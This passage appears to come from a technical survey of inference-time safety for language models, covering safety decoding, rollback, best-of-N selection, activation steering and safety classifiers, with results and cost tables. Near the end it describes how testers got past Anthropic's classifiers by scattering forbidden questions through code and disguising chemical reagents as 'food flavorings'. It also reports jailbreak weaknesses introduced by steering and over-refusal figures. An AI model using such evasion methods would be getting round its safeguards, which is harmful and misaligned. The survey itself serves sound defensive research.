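In a test with a higher mixing weight, mixing only three tokens was enough for a 92.7% refusal rate on AdvBench. But the original model writes everything after the mixed tokens. DeepSeek-Math-7B tended to refuse for six tokens and then give the harmful answer, so Chawla and colleagues extended the mixing to twenty tokens. On WildJailbreak, whose longer prompts hide the harmful request, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose only from 13.3% to 19.7%.

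Chawla and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Math lost only 0.4 points on GSM8K, but they measured this with one candidate reply, no judge and a more permissive instruction to the safer model. They don't report the mathematics score for the setting that produced the main safety results, so the effect on ability is less certain than this small drop suggests.

### Checking, rolling back and retrying

Mixing changes harmless replies as well as harmful ones. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, first measured how bad this can be with contrastive decoding, which subtracts the scores of a deliberately unsafe model from those of the main model. At full strength on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, harmful replies fell from 12.28% to 6.55%. The quality score of replies that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost zero. (The score is the percentage of comparisons with GPT-4o's answers that a reply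 wins, with GPT-4o as the judge.)

CARE intervenes only after a guard model finds a problem, and unlike a screen that only stops or reroutes a reply, it rewrites the latest passage. The software holds back the latest 40 tokens in a buffer that the user can't see. After every 20 new tokens, the guard model checks the request and the reply so far. If it finds a problem, the software deletes the buffer, restores the model's stored state from 40 tokens earlier and rewrites the passage, making up to five attempts.

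When the software only drew new tokens after a rollback, 10.06% of replies were still harmful. Each attempt starts from the same request and the same earlier words, which may already be leading towards a harmful answer. Hu and colleagues got better results by asking the model to criticise what it had written and putting that criticism, which began with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized", into the reply.

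| Method after a rollback | Harmful replies | Quality score | Average wait, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw again | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Contrastive decoding, full strength | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Self-criticism | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

The most striking result came from contrastive decoding, which made the model safer when limited to passages that the guard had flagged than when used everywhere. Limiting it this way also preserved most of the quality.

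The wait, which averaged 57 tokens, is the number of tokens the software generates while the user sees nothing new. Filling the buffer at the start accounts for 40 of them, so self-criticism added about 17 on average, or fewer than one rollback for every two replies. The test requests came from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and ordinary traffic would probably trigger far fewer rollbacks. At 50 tokens a second, 57 tokens would take a little over a second, plus the time the guard model needs for its checks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated checking could be an obstacle to deployment.

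A larger buffer is a much better use of extra waiting time than more attempts. With a buffer of 20 tokens, extra attempts stopped reducing the harmful share at about 4.5%. With one attempt and a larger buffer, the share fell to about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens. With a larger buffer, the guard checks more of the reply before the user sees it, and the rollback removes more of the text that led to the problem. Quality declined gradually in both cases.

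Hu and colleagues also tried a faster version that rolls back once and then keeps the intervention on until the end of the reply, with no further checks. With full-strength contrastive decoding, the wait fell from 57.71 to 39.91 tokens and harmful replies from 4.57% to 3.54%, but the quality score also fell, from 49.63 to 45.41. The harm figures throughout come from a classifier with 13 billion parameters, almost twice the size of the model under test. If the same classifier also triggered the rollbacks, these figures are too favourable, because harmful text it can't recognise would be neither rolled back nor counted.

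### Choosing among several replies

The third design, best-of-N sampling, generates N complete replies and selects one. It needs only the text of the replies, so a business can use it with a hosted model that doesn't expose its probabilities.

Suppose again that 5% of replies are harmful, and that a perfect checker reads three independent samples for each prompt. All three would be harmful for 0.05³, or 0.0125%, of prompts, and generating them would take three times the computation of a single reply. Drawing replies one at a time and stopping at the first safe one would take about 1.05 replies per prompt on average, but users whose first reply was rejected would wait longer.

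Real checkers make mistakes. If this one misses 10% of harmful replies and passes every harmless one, the harmful share of the replies it accepts is

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10) ≈ 0.5%

Choosing at random among the accepted replies keeps this share at about 0.5%, no matter how many samples the model draws. Extra samples help find a reply that passes but do not improve the checker.

The calculation also assumes that every request carries the same 5% risk. If the model instead answers the same 5% of requests harmfully every time and the rest safely, drawing three samples still leaves that 5% without a safe reply. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) examines this in models that had learned to reason about safety from stronger models. Eight replies were drawn for each harmful request, and in many of the cases where a single sample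 had failed, more than half of the eight were safe.

Finding the safe replies is harder. Choosing a reply at random made almost no difference, and choosing the one the model was most certain about raised the attack success rate by 46% to 87%. Pathmanathan and Huang had noticed that unsafe replies produce activations much like those of the original model before safety training, so they chose the reply whose activations were least similar. This reduced attack success by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, compared with sampling a single reply. It also lowered the mathematics score by 7.6% and the general knowledge score by 11.4%, perhaps because the reply least like the original model's is not always the most accurate.

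Many systems filter replies for safety and then return the one that a reward model scores highest. This can make a small leak in the filter much worse, as Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) prove in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. In the example above, 0.5% of all samples are harmful and get past the checker. Suppose the reward model prefers these to any safe reply, which could happen if it values detailed answers and the safe replies are refusals. The system then returns a harmful reply whenever at least one of them turns up, with probability

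1 − (1 − 0.005)^N

This is 1.5% for three samples, 3.9% for eight and 39% for a hundred. The assumption is extreme, but the proof needs only that harmful replies dominate the very highest scores. Good average accuracy therefore does not guarantee safety. Wachi and colleagues construct cases where the average errors of both the filter and the reward model are arbitrarily small, yet a harmful choice becomes almost certain with enough samples.

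Best-of-N stays fairly close to the original model. No reply can become more than N times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is at most log N, or about 4.6 for a hundred samples. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also treats best-of-N as limited in this way unless N grows exponentially. But with a hundred samples, a very rare and very dangerous reply can become a hundred times as likely without much change in the overall distribution. The same paper notes that performance often rises and then falls as N increases.

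One remedy is to select less aggressively. Wachi and colleagues weight accepted replies by their scores and then choose at random, with a limit on how much weight can gather on a few of them. If κ is the harmful share of accepted replies and C measures this concentration (1 for purely random choice), the chance of returning a harmful reply is at most

κ + √((C − 1) κ (1 − κ))

For κ = 0.5% and C = 2 this is about 7.7%. The limit no longer depends on the number of samples, but it is loose, and even C = 1 leaves the original 0.5%. Another approach subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward instead of using a separate filter. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports more than 90% safe replies this way with ten samples, compared with 60% for an earlier safety-training method. The sampled model had already had safety training, so the improvement can't be attributed to selection alone, and the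 paper notes that more samples may stop helping when the scores contain errors.

### What the extra passes cost

Published slowdowns range from a few per cent to more than sixfold, measured on very different hardware and against very different baselines. *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents SafeCoDe, a method for models that read images as well as text. SafeCoDe compares the model's word scores for the real image with those for a copy blurred by random noise, to find the words that depend on the picture. A judge model then decides whether the request is safe in that setting, and SafeCoDe raises or lowers the scores of refusal words in the first five tokens.

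| Method | Extra work | Model and hardware | Time relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignBeam, standard | 3B helper for the first tokens, three full replies, a judge | 7B–8B models, one RTX 6000 Pro | 4.6–6.6× |
| AlignBeam, budget | 3B helper for three tokens, one reply, no judge | Same | About 2× |
| Anchored Decoding | 1.8B helper at every token | Llama 3.1 70B, two H200s | 1.1× |
| SafeCoDe, GPT-4o judge | One judgement per request | Qwen3-VL-32B, GPT-4o over a network | 1.15–1.24× |
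| SafeCoDe, 3B judge | One judgement per request | Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.04–1.07× |

The baseline is the unprotected model for every method except SafeCoDe. Liu and colleagues compare SafeCoDe with generation that already includes the contrast between the two images, which needs a second pass through the main model. Their figures therefore cover only the time added by the judge, and the full overhead must be higher. With GPT-4o as the judge, generation took 13.82 seconds per request on one benchmark, and the judgement took another 3.33 seconds.

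Much of the variation in slowdown comes from the size of the helper model and the number of extra passes. A helper that runs at every token adds arithmetic in proportion to its size, as a classifier does. Anchored Decoding pairs a 1.8B helper with a 70B model, which adds 2.6%. The measured slowdown is larger because the chips also have to coordinate the two models and combine their probabilities. A rival method timed by He and colleagues runs the 70B model twice for each token and took 2.0 times as long as the model alone. Two other methods used the same pair of models as Anchored Decoding and almost identical arithmetic but took 1.3 times as long, so the software also affects speed.

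AlignBeam's helper model is relatively large, with 3 billion parameters to the main model's 7 or 8 billion, but finishing and judging three replies took most of the time, about 69%. With Llama-3.1-8B, a request took 16.9 seconds instead of 3.3. Generating the mixed tokens after the first took about 30% of that time, or some five seconds, which is longer than a whole ordinary reply. Fifteen tokens should not take that long, so better software could probably shorten this considerably. The budget mode kept roughly 80% of the safety gain. Its extra work comes almost entirely at the start, so the relative slowdown should shrink for replies longer than the 150-token limit in these tests.

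If the alternative is safety training on 100 million tokens, the break-even formula 3D/f gives about 3 billion served tokens for a 1.1× slowdown and 75 million for a fivefold one. These figures are rough because they use time as a stand-in for the amount of computation. A server with spare capacity can write several replies in parallel, which reduces the delay, but on a busy server the extra replies take capacity from other users.

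The slowdown also doesn't measure how long the user waits for the first text. Anchored Decoding can send each token as soon as it is chosen, and its time to first token rose only from 181 to 196 milliseconds. CARE holds back a buffer of tokens. Best-of-N and AlignBeam's standard setting can't show anything until the candidates are complete and the judge has picked one.

Using a smaller helper model saves computation but can make the decisions worse. Chawla and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-7B-Base with safer models of two sizes. With the 7B helper, it refused 94.6% of HarmBench's standard harmful requests and 41.1% of the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard. With the 0.5B helper, it refused fewer of the harmful requests (70.7%) and more of the harmless ones (62.8%). SafeCoDe's judge model involves a similar tradeoff. After fine-tuning, a 3B judge added less than a third of the delay that GPT-4o did,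 but the system wrongly refused 9.95% of harmless requests, compared with 6.33% with GPT-4o as the judge. Without SafeCoDe, Qwen3-VL-32B wrongly refused 23.67%.

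## Changing internal activations: steering and its effects on other behaviour

Activation steering usually changes the activations between two layers, earlier in the forward pass than decoding-time interventions act. It relies on the observation that many behaviours correspond, at least roughly, to directions in activation space. If moving the activations in one direction makes a model's answers more honest, software can add a vector in that direction while the model runs.

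### Computing and adding the vector

Most methods begin with contrasting examples. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, examines a standard recipe called contrastive activation addition. Each example pairs a question with two opposite answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The software runs the model on both versions, records the activations at the answer in a chosen layer, and averages the differences over N pairs:

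v = (1/N) Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

Differences peculiar to one question mostly cancel out, and what the pairs have in common remains. This is the steering vector. Raj used between 204 and 900 pairs for each behaviour. When a user later sends a request, the software replaces the activation h in that layer with

h' = h + αv

where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

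The effect of steering depends on the vector's direction. In Raj's tests on new questions, the learned vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Random vectors of the same length and vectors learned from the same pairs with shuffled labels had almost no effect.

The best layer differs from model to model. It was between 11 and 16 in three models with 32 layers, and between 17 and 19 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28. Anyone who changes the model therefore has to search for the best layer again.

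In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) find the direction by training a simple classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. In most of their tests this gives nearly the same direction as averaging, but the classifier also supplies a threshold between the two sets. They gave Llama-3.3-70B standing instructions to hide a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and had another model score its honesty from 0 to 100. Steering raised the score from 24 to 75. The score was 93 when the instructions were honest.

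The score depends heavily on which tokens the software steers. Steering both the prompt and the reply gave the score of 75, while steering only the reply gave 38. By the time the reply begins, the model has already processed the instruction to lie, and later tokens continue to use the stored results.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, steer only a few tokens of the prompt. They argue that steering every token can reduce the quality of the text, however carefully one chooses the strength. Their prompt-only vectors outperformed ordinary steering vectors on AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether steering can work a concept into a reply, provided that the strength and direction were trained together. The concepts are things like the Golden Gate Bridge, so the result is only indirect evidence about safety.

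### Steering only some requests

A fixed vector pushes on a recipe for soup as hard as on a recipe for poison. Conditional steering tries to leave the soup alone. Herbster and colleagues measure how far each token's activation already lies along the steering direction, ρ = ⟨h, v̂⟩, where v̂ is the vector scaled to length one. If ρ is above the classifier's threshold m, the software does nothing. Below it, they tested two corrections:

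- Move to a target s: h' = h + (s − ρ)v̂
- Mirror across the threshold: h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

Suppose the threshold is 10, the target is 20 and α is 1. A token at 2 is clearly on the wrong side, and the target rule moves it by 18 and the mirror rule by 16. For a borderline token at 9.9, the target rule moves it by 10.1 and the mirror rule by only 0.2, so a small misjudgement does much less damage under the mirror rule.

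Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, use a separate direction for each of twenty safety principles, such as preventing physical harm or protecting privacy. For each principle, they average the activations of prompts that led to safe output and, separately, those of prompts that led to unsafe output. The direction runs from the unsafe average to the safe one. They apply a direction to a new prompt only if the prompt's activation is closer to that principle's unsafe average than to its safe one.

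In a small test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, this selection cut the number of unsafe results from 12 out of 20 to 3. Applying all twenty directions to every prompt cut it only to 11. Irrelevant directions quickly add up to a large change in the activations. Even if all twenty were at right angles to each other, their sum would be about four and a half times as long as any one of them.

A third approach builds the selection into the arithmetic. AlphaSteer, which Herbster and colleagues list among methods that adapt to the input, uses what mathematicians call a null-space constraint. In general terms, one collects the activations of many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H, and learns a matrix Δ that produces the steering:

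h' = h + αΔh, with ΔH = 0

Under this condition, any combination of harmless activations gets no push. For example, if each activation were a list of three numbers and harmless prompts used only the first two, the push could depend on the third alone. In practice, a large enough collection of harmless prompts will use nearly every direction at least slightly, so the method has to treat weakly used directions as unused. The protection is therefore approximate, and weakest for harmless prompts unlike those in the collection.

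### What happens as the strength grows

Within a moderate range, doubling α roughly doubles the effect. Beyond that range the text deteriorates, and part of the reason is simple geometry. Each layer of a typical model rescales its input to a standard length before using it, so a large added vector leaves less room for everything else. Raj measures strength as η, the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation. If the two are at right angles, rescaling shrinks the original activation to this fraction of its usual size:

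1 / √(1 + η²)

The fraction is 0.98 for η = 0.2, 0.71 for η = 1 and 0.45 for η = 2. At very high strengths, the later layers would receive almost the same input whatever the user asked.

Herbster and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they steered Llama-3.3-70B toward compassion with a fixed vector. The best steering strength was α = 2. At α = 4 and above, replies grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, and at high strengths the score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell below the 25% expected from guessing. Even at α = 2, the model began to repeat itself in long conversations. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn, whereas it stayed stable under the mirror rule.

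*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off on AxBench. With older methods, stronger steering puts more of the concept into the reply but makes the model less fluent and worse at following instructions.

Steering too strongly can also reduce the safety gain itself. When Li and colleagues tried strengths from 0.5 to 2.5, weak steering did little, 2.0 worked best, and 2.5 lost part of the benefit. These strengths are large because α is measured relative to the length of the activation. However, the software applies the push only once, at the last layer, while the model reads the prompt. As written, their algorithm can then change only the choice of the reply's first token, since no later layer reads the altered activation and stores it for later use. That would make it closely related to the decoding methods that correct a reply's opening words.

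Steering each of the first eight tokens of the reply appeared to be the best setting tested on the 7-billion-parameter model, where the unsafe share fell by 65 percentage points. But the replies were repetitive or off-topic, and the judge had marked them safe because they contained no harmful instructions. Any search for the best α that uses only a safety score can therefore select a setting that breaks the model.

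### What steering costs to run

Adding a fixed vector to a model's activations takes very little compute. Each activation in Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, so scaling a vector and adding it takes 8,192 operations per token, while a forward pass takes about 16 billion. The calculated overhead is 0.00005%, and checking a threshold first roughly doubles it. At 0.00005%, the break-even formula 3D/f shows that the model would have to serve about 600 trillion tokens before steering used as much compute as safety training on 100 million tokens.

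Herbster and colleagues also measured the time per token. Llama-3.3-70B on four H100 chips took 60.88 milliseconds without steering, 60.62 with a fixed vector, 60.84 with the target rule and 61.29 with the mirror rule. The spread is about 1%, and the fixed vector was slightly faster than no steering, so these differences are noise. Memory use rose by 0.3 gigabytes out of about 142.

They served one request at a time, though, and make no claim about batches, in which a chip handles many users' requests together. Nearly all large services work in batches. Two things could raise the overhead there:

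- Requests in the same batch may need different vectors, different strengths or no steering at all, and the software has to keep track of which is which.
- Fast serving software combines many small steps into a few large ones, and an intervention in the middle of the model can force it to split them up again.

Both would add a delay that depends little on the amount of arithmetic. At 61 milliseconds per token, such a delay is easy to miss. In Manohararajah and Thangarasa's test, a B300 chip serving sixteen users of Qwen3-1.7B took about 6.8 milliseconds per token for each user. A delay of 0.67 milliseconds, the whole spread in the Llama measurements, would be about 10% of that. Li and colleagues reported an overhead within a few per cent, but they also used research software instead of a fast serving engine. None of these studies measured how steering affects the total number of tokens a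 busy server can produce.

Some newer methods replace the fixed vector with a neural network that computes the change to the activations, and they require much more computation. HyperSteer runs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to turn a written description of the behaviour into a vector. FLAS uses a smaller network but runs it three times for every token, moving the activation in three steps along a path that can bend. Jin and colleagues, who propose FLAS, timed both methods on one A100 chip, again with one request at a time.

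| Model and method | Reading the prompt | Each token of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, no steering | 35.0 ms | 34.1 ms |
| Gemma-2-2B, HyperSteer | 124.1 ms | 34.8 ms |
| Gemma-2-2B, FLAS | 55.1 ms | 51.8 ms |
| Gemma-2-9B, no steering | 57.0 ms | 57.2 ms |
| Gemma-2-9B, HyperSteer | 182.3 ms | 57.9 ms |
| Gemma-2-9B, FLAS | 93.6 ms | 79.5 ms |

HyperSteer's 3.5-fold slowdown on the smaller model has little effect on total time because it happens only once per reply. It adds 89 milliseconds to a reply that takes more than four seconds to write. FLAS adds 18 milliseconds to every token, or over two seconds for a reply of 128 tokens. Jin and colleagues expect better software to cut this overhead from 39–52% to 18–30%.

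FLAS can follow a description of a behaviour it never saw in training. On such behaviours, it scored 1.015 out of 2 with the smaller model, compared with 0.762 for writing an instruction in the prompt. With the larger model, the scores were 1.113 and 1.091, a very small gain for a 39% slowdown.

A simple steering vector takes more work before deployment than during it. Developers have to find the right layer and strength for each model and then check for damage, which can be considerable.

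### Loss of ability

Raj looks for the strongest steering that lowers a model's score by no more than a set number of points on any of three benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school science and common sense. The 56 cases combined four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, seven behaviours and two directions (more of the behaviour or less). For each case, Raj chose the steering strength on one set of questions, then tested that same strength on new ones. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour and kept the drop on every benchmark within the limit.

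| Allowed loss | Cases with a usable strength | Survived on new questions | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the strictest limit, a one-point loss, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, so nearly all the failures came from lost ability. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because one point on a 1,500-question benchmark is only 15 answers and Raj required statistical confidence that the loss stayed within the limit. Even so, a developer who will accept only a one-point loss on these models should expect most vectors to be unusable.

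The budget limits losses only on the tasks it includes. Raj left out GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and accuracy on it fell by an average of 10.24 points under the three-point settings. The test used just 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases, but the average is hard to dismiss.

Success on multiple-choice questions also didn't always carry over to written replies. On a scale from 0 to 4, the models' average refusal score was 2.62 without steering. Steering away from refusal lowered it to 2.25, but steering toward refusal also lowered it, to 2.51. A vector that makes a model pick the refusing answer in a test may therefore do nothing to make it refuse a real request. When Raj steered Llama 3.1 away from refusal, seven of the 24 refusal prompts produced replies that never ended.

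Conditional steering reduces the loss, but not reliably. Herbster and colleagues compared their three rules on Llama-3.3-70B. The first and third numeric columns show how well each rule restored a trait that the standing instructions told the model to suppress. The MMLU columns show accuracy under the same steering.

| Rule | Honesty score | MMLU, honesty vector | Compassion score | MMLU, compassion vector |
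|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Fixed vector | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Move to target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

When steering for honesty, the target rule did more damage than the fixed vector, although it is supposed to leave good tokens alone. The problem was neutral text, such as exam questions, which is neither honest nor dishonest. The classifier used for the threshold was trained only on honest and dishonest replies, so it had no examples of where neutral text belongs. On Llama, many activations from neutral text fell on the dishonest side of the threshold or close to it, and the target rule moved those below the threshold the full distance. The target rule did not have this problem on Qwen3.6-27B.

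The mirror rule preserved far more ability but restored less honesty. Some of its advantage may simply come from pushing less hard.

The effect on ability varies just as much among reasoning models. Li and colleagues applied their twenty-principle method to three of them and counted the unsafe final answers to about 2,000 harmful prompts. They tested ability on BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), GSM8K and MMLU.

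| Model | Unsafe answers | BBH | GSM8K | MMLU | Average change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 587 → 489 | 53.6% → 38.4% | 74.5% → 75.2% | 37.6% → 35.1% | −5.7 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 360 → 203 | 94.4% → 90.4% | 73.4% → 77.0% | 55.5% → 50.6% | −1.8 points |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 212 → 161 | 88.8% → 84.4% | 70.7% → 57.4% | 29.5% → 21.3% | −8.6 points |

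The losses varied more by model and benchmark than the averages show. The smallest model lost 15 points on BBH and none on GSM8K, while MiMo lost 13 points on GSM8K and four on BBH. MiMo's MMLU score after steering is below chance, which suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in the required format.

Steering cut the number of MiMo's unsafe reasoning traces from 237 to 54, a benefit that changing only the final answer could not provide. The model's written reasoning can contain dangerous details even when the answer is a refusal. The evaluation did not measure over-refusal, so some of the safety improvement may come from refusing harmless requests too.

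### Side effects on other behaviour

Benchmarks of ability miss most of the ways a reply can change. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes systematically across 67 behaviours, including conciseness, showing initiative and detecting harmful intent. They computed a vector for each behaviour in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and about 50 vectors per model reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. They steered with each of these at five strengths, and a judge model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They then measured how quickly each score rose or fell as the strength increased. This took about 128,000 replies per model.

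Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its own. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. On Gemma-3-4B, steering for initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering for detecting harmful intent affected 9.

A single pattern, ranging from short, plain replies to long, elaborate ones, accounts for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Almost any steering vector can also make a model wordier or terser. But about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern from the data.

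Ong and colleagues found that the angle between two steering vectors is a weak predictor of side effects. Similarity between directions explains at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and similarity to the refusal direction showed no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal. Developers often use this angle to check for side effects, on the assumption that a new vector nearly at right angles to the refusal vector will not affect refusal.

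One reason is that similarity is symmetric, so it cannot correctly predict the side effects in both directions when they have opposite signs. On Gemma-3-4B, steering for thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering for admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

Their alternative follows the vector through the model. From ordinary, unsteered text they learn a matrix W that predicts the activations a few layers later, and for each behaviour j a probe r_j that estimates its score from those later activations. The forecast for steering with vector v_i is

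⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩

The method needs only about 1,300 to 2,000 replies per model. For the tenth of effects it forecast to be largest, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Knowing which behaviours are easily disturbed was a better way to predict the size of an effect. A developer could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but an error rate of about one in four is far too high for it to replace the tests.

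These vectors covered general behaviour, and most had nothing to do with safety. According to Herbster and colleagues, SteeringSafety, a benchmark that spans 17 safety datasets, similarly found that steering one trait often changes others unintentionally. They also note that the benchmark doesn't check whether the steered text is still coherent, so some apparent changes in behaviour could come from incoherent text.

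A more worrying possibility is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Earlier work that Herbster and colleagues cite found that a single direction in activation space can both cause and remove this misalignment, and that vectors computed from one bad example can have broad effects. Steering can therefore cause general misbehaviour without changing the weights. These results are good reasons to check the examples used to compute a vector, and the sign of α, though neither implies that an ordinary safety vector would cause such misbehaviour.

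Herbster and colleagues tested the opposite use, steering to correct misalignment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering with the honesty vector, computed from the original model, lowered the rate to 24.2% with the target rule and 20.8% with the mirror rule. On a separate honesty test, the steered model did better than the original. Steering fully restored honesty but removed only about half of the other misbehaviour, so the two are evidently distinct inside the model.

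### Can the cost to safety be separated out?

Steering can reduce over-refusal by pushing a model slightly toward compliance, for example when it won't explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five steering methods for this purpose on models with up to 8 billion parameters. All five reduced over-refusal while largely preserving fluency, general knowledge and mathematical ability, and the models still refused plainly harmful requests. The steered models thus passed the usual checks, but they were substantially more likely than the unsteered ones to comply when the same harmful requests came with a jailbreak.

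A simple example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal refusal signal is above 5. A plainly harmful request scores 10, a disguised one scores 6 and the prop knife request scores 5.5. Steering subtracts 2 from every score. The model now helps with the prop knife and still refuses the plainly harmful request, which scores 8, but it also answers the disguised request, which scores 4. Real models are more complicated, but any method that reduces the margin by which a model refuses will cause failures on harmful requests that the model only narrowly refused before.

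Steering made the models consistently and significantly more vulnerable to jailbreaks even when the methods were designed to keep refusals of harmful requests, so the problem may come from steering itself and not just from a crude vector. If over-refusal and justified refusal have different directions, the part they share can be removed from the vector. Partial orthogonalisation, one of the five methods, does this with the same formula that SAVeR² applies to conflicting gradients in training. Goyal and Daumé also made versions of the other four methods that explicitly try to keep refusals of harmful requests.

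The likely weakness is that the direction for justified refusal comes from plainly harmful requests, while a jailbreak makes a harmful request look like something else to the model. Removing that direction from the steering vector preserves refusal of the plainly harmful requests but may do little to preserve refusal of disguised ones. The work of Ong and colleagues gives a second reason for doubt, since the fact that two vectors are orthogonal in one layer is poor evidence that they won't interfere with each other in later layers.

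Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern in a case unrelated to refusal. They steered models to rely on a supplied document when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. This worked, and the models still answered well when they had no document, but they became easier to mislead with irrelevant or distracting text.

The reply is still partly right, because selective steering does reduce side effects on anything the developer measures and includes. The mirror rule preserved most of the MMLU score, and choosing among twenty directions worked far better than applying them all. The direction of steering also matters. Li and colleagues steered toward safety instead of away from refusal and tested the result on prompts from four new sources, some of them jailbreaks. Unsafe final answers fell by 19.5% to 48.1%, depending on the model. So steering doesn't always make a model more vulnerable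 to attack, and the danger is greatest when the purpose is to make the model more willing to help.

Adding jailbreaks to the contrasting examples might extend the protection to disguised requests, although new kinds of attack would need new examples. Developers could at least include jailbreaks in their tests. Goyal and Daumé list twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks, none of which included a test of whether related behaviour held up under adversarial prompts.

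## Classifiers and probes that screen requests and replies

A screen checks the text, or the activations behind it, and stops the exchange if it detects a problem. Unlike safety training, decoding methods and steering, which all change what a model writes, a screen leaves the model's weights and probabilities alone, so the model's abilities stay intact. The side effects are delay, expense and harmless requests blocked by mistake.

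### What the classifier reads

An input classifier reads the prompt before the model replies. An output classifier reads the reply, ideally while the model is still writing it, so it has to judge unfinished text. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to predict, after every token, whether the complete reply would turn out to be harmful. Apart from a term that preserves the classifier's general grasp of language, the loss for one reply is

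−Σ_t [ y log p_t + (1 − y) log(1 − p_t) ]

where y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and p_t is the predicted probability of harm after t tokens. The serving software stops the reply as soon as p_t passes a threshold. Users can therefore read the text as it appears, but the software can't take back what they have already seen. In Anthropic's first bug-bounty trial, a fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. One apparent success against the system turned out to depend on that fault.

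The training examples come from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies for each category, and software then translates them, paraphrases them and wraps them in known jailbreaks. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and retrains the classifier.

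In results Anthropic published in January 2025, a system with input and output classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of types excluded from its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised serving costs by 23.7% and refusals on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype for prizes of up to $15,000, and nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. That prototype refused far more often than the later system, so the human trial result and the 0.38-point increase apply to different versions.

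Testers later found two ways around this design. An attacker could get past the input classifier by scattering a forbidden question through a harmless-looking computer program and telling the model to reassemble it. An attacker could also get past a classifier that saw only the reply by having the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". These tricks make the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The gap suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

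The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then keeps reading the reply with the prompt in view. It used about 50% more compute than the separate classifiers because a larger model had to read the reply. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and there would be about a one in five chance of finding two or fewer.

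### Sending only suspicious traffic to the larger model

Most traffic is plainly harmless, so it is wasteful to run an expensive classifier on all of it. In a cascade, a small classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. If the small classifier costs a fraction c of the larger one and escalates a share e of the traffic, the cost relative to running the larger one on everything is

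c + e

Cunningham and colleagues used a small classifier that needed about a third as much compute as a larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. Together, the two therefore use about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the larger classifier on all traffic, and the small classifier accounts for 0.33/0.43, or about 77%, of that.

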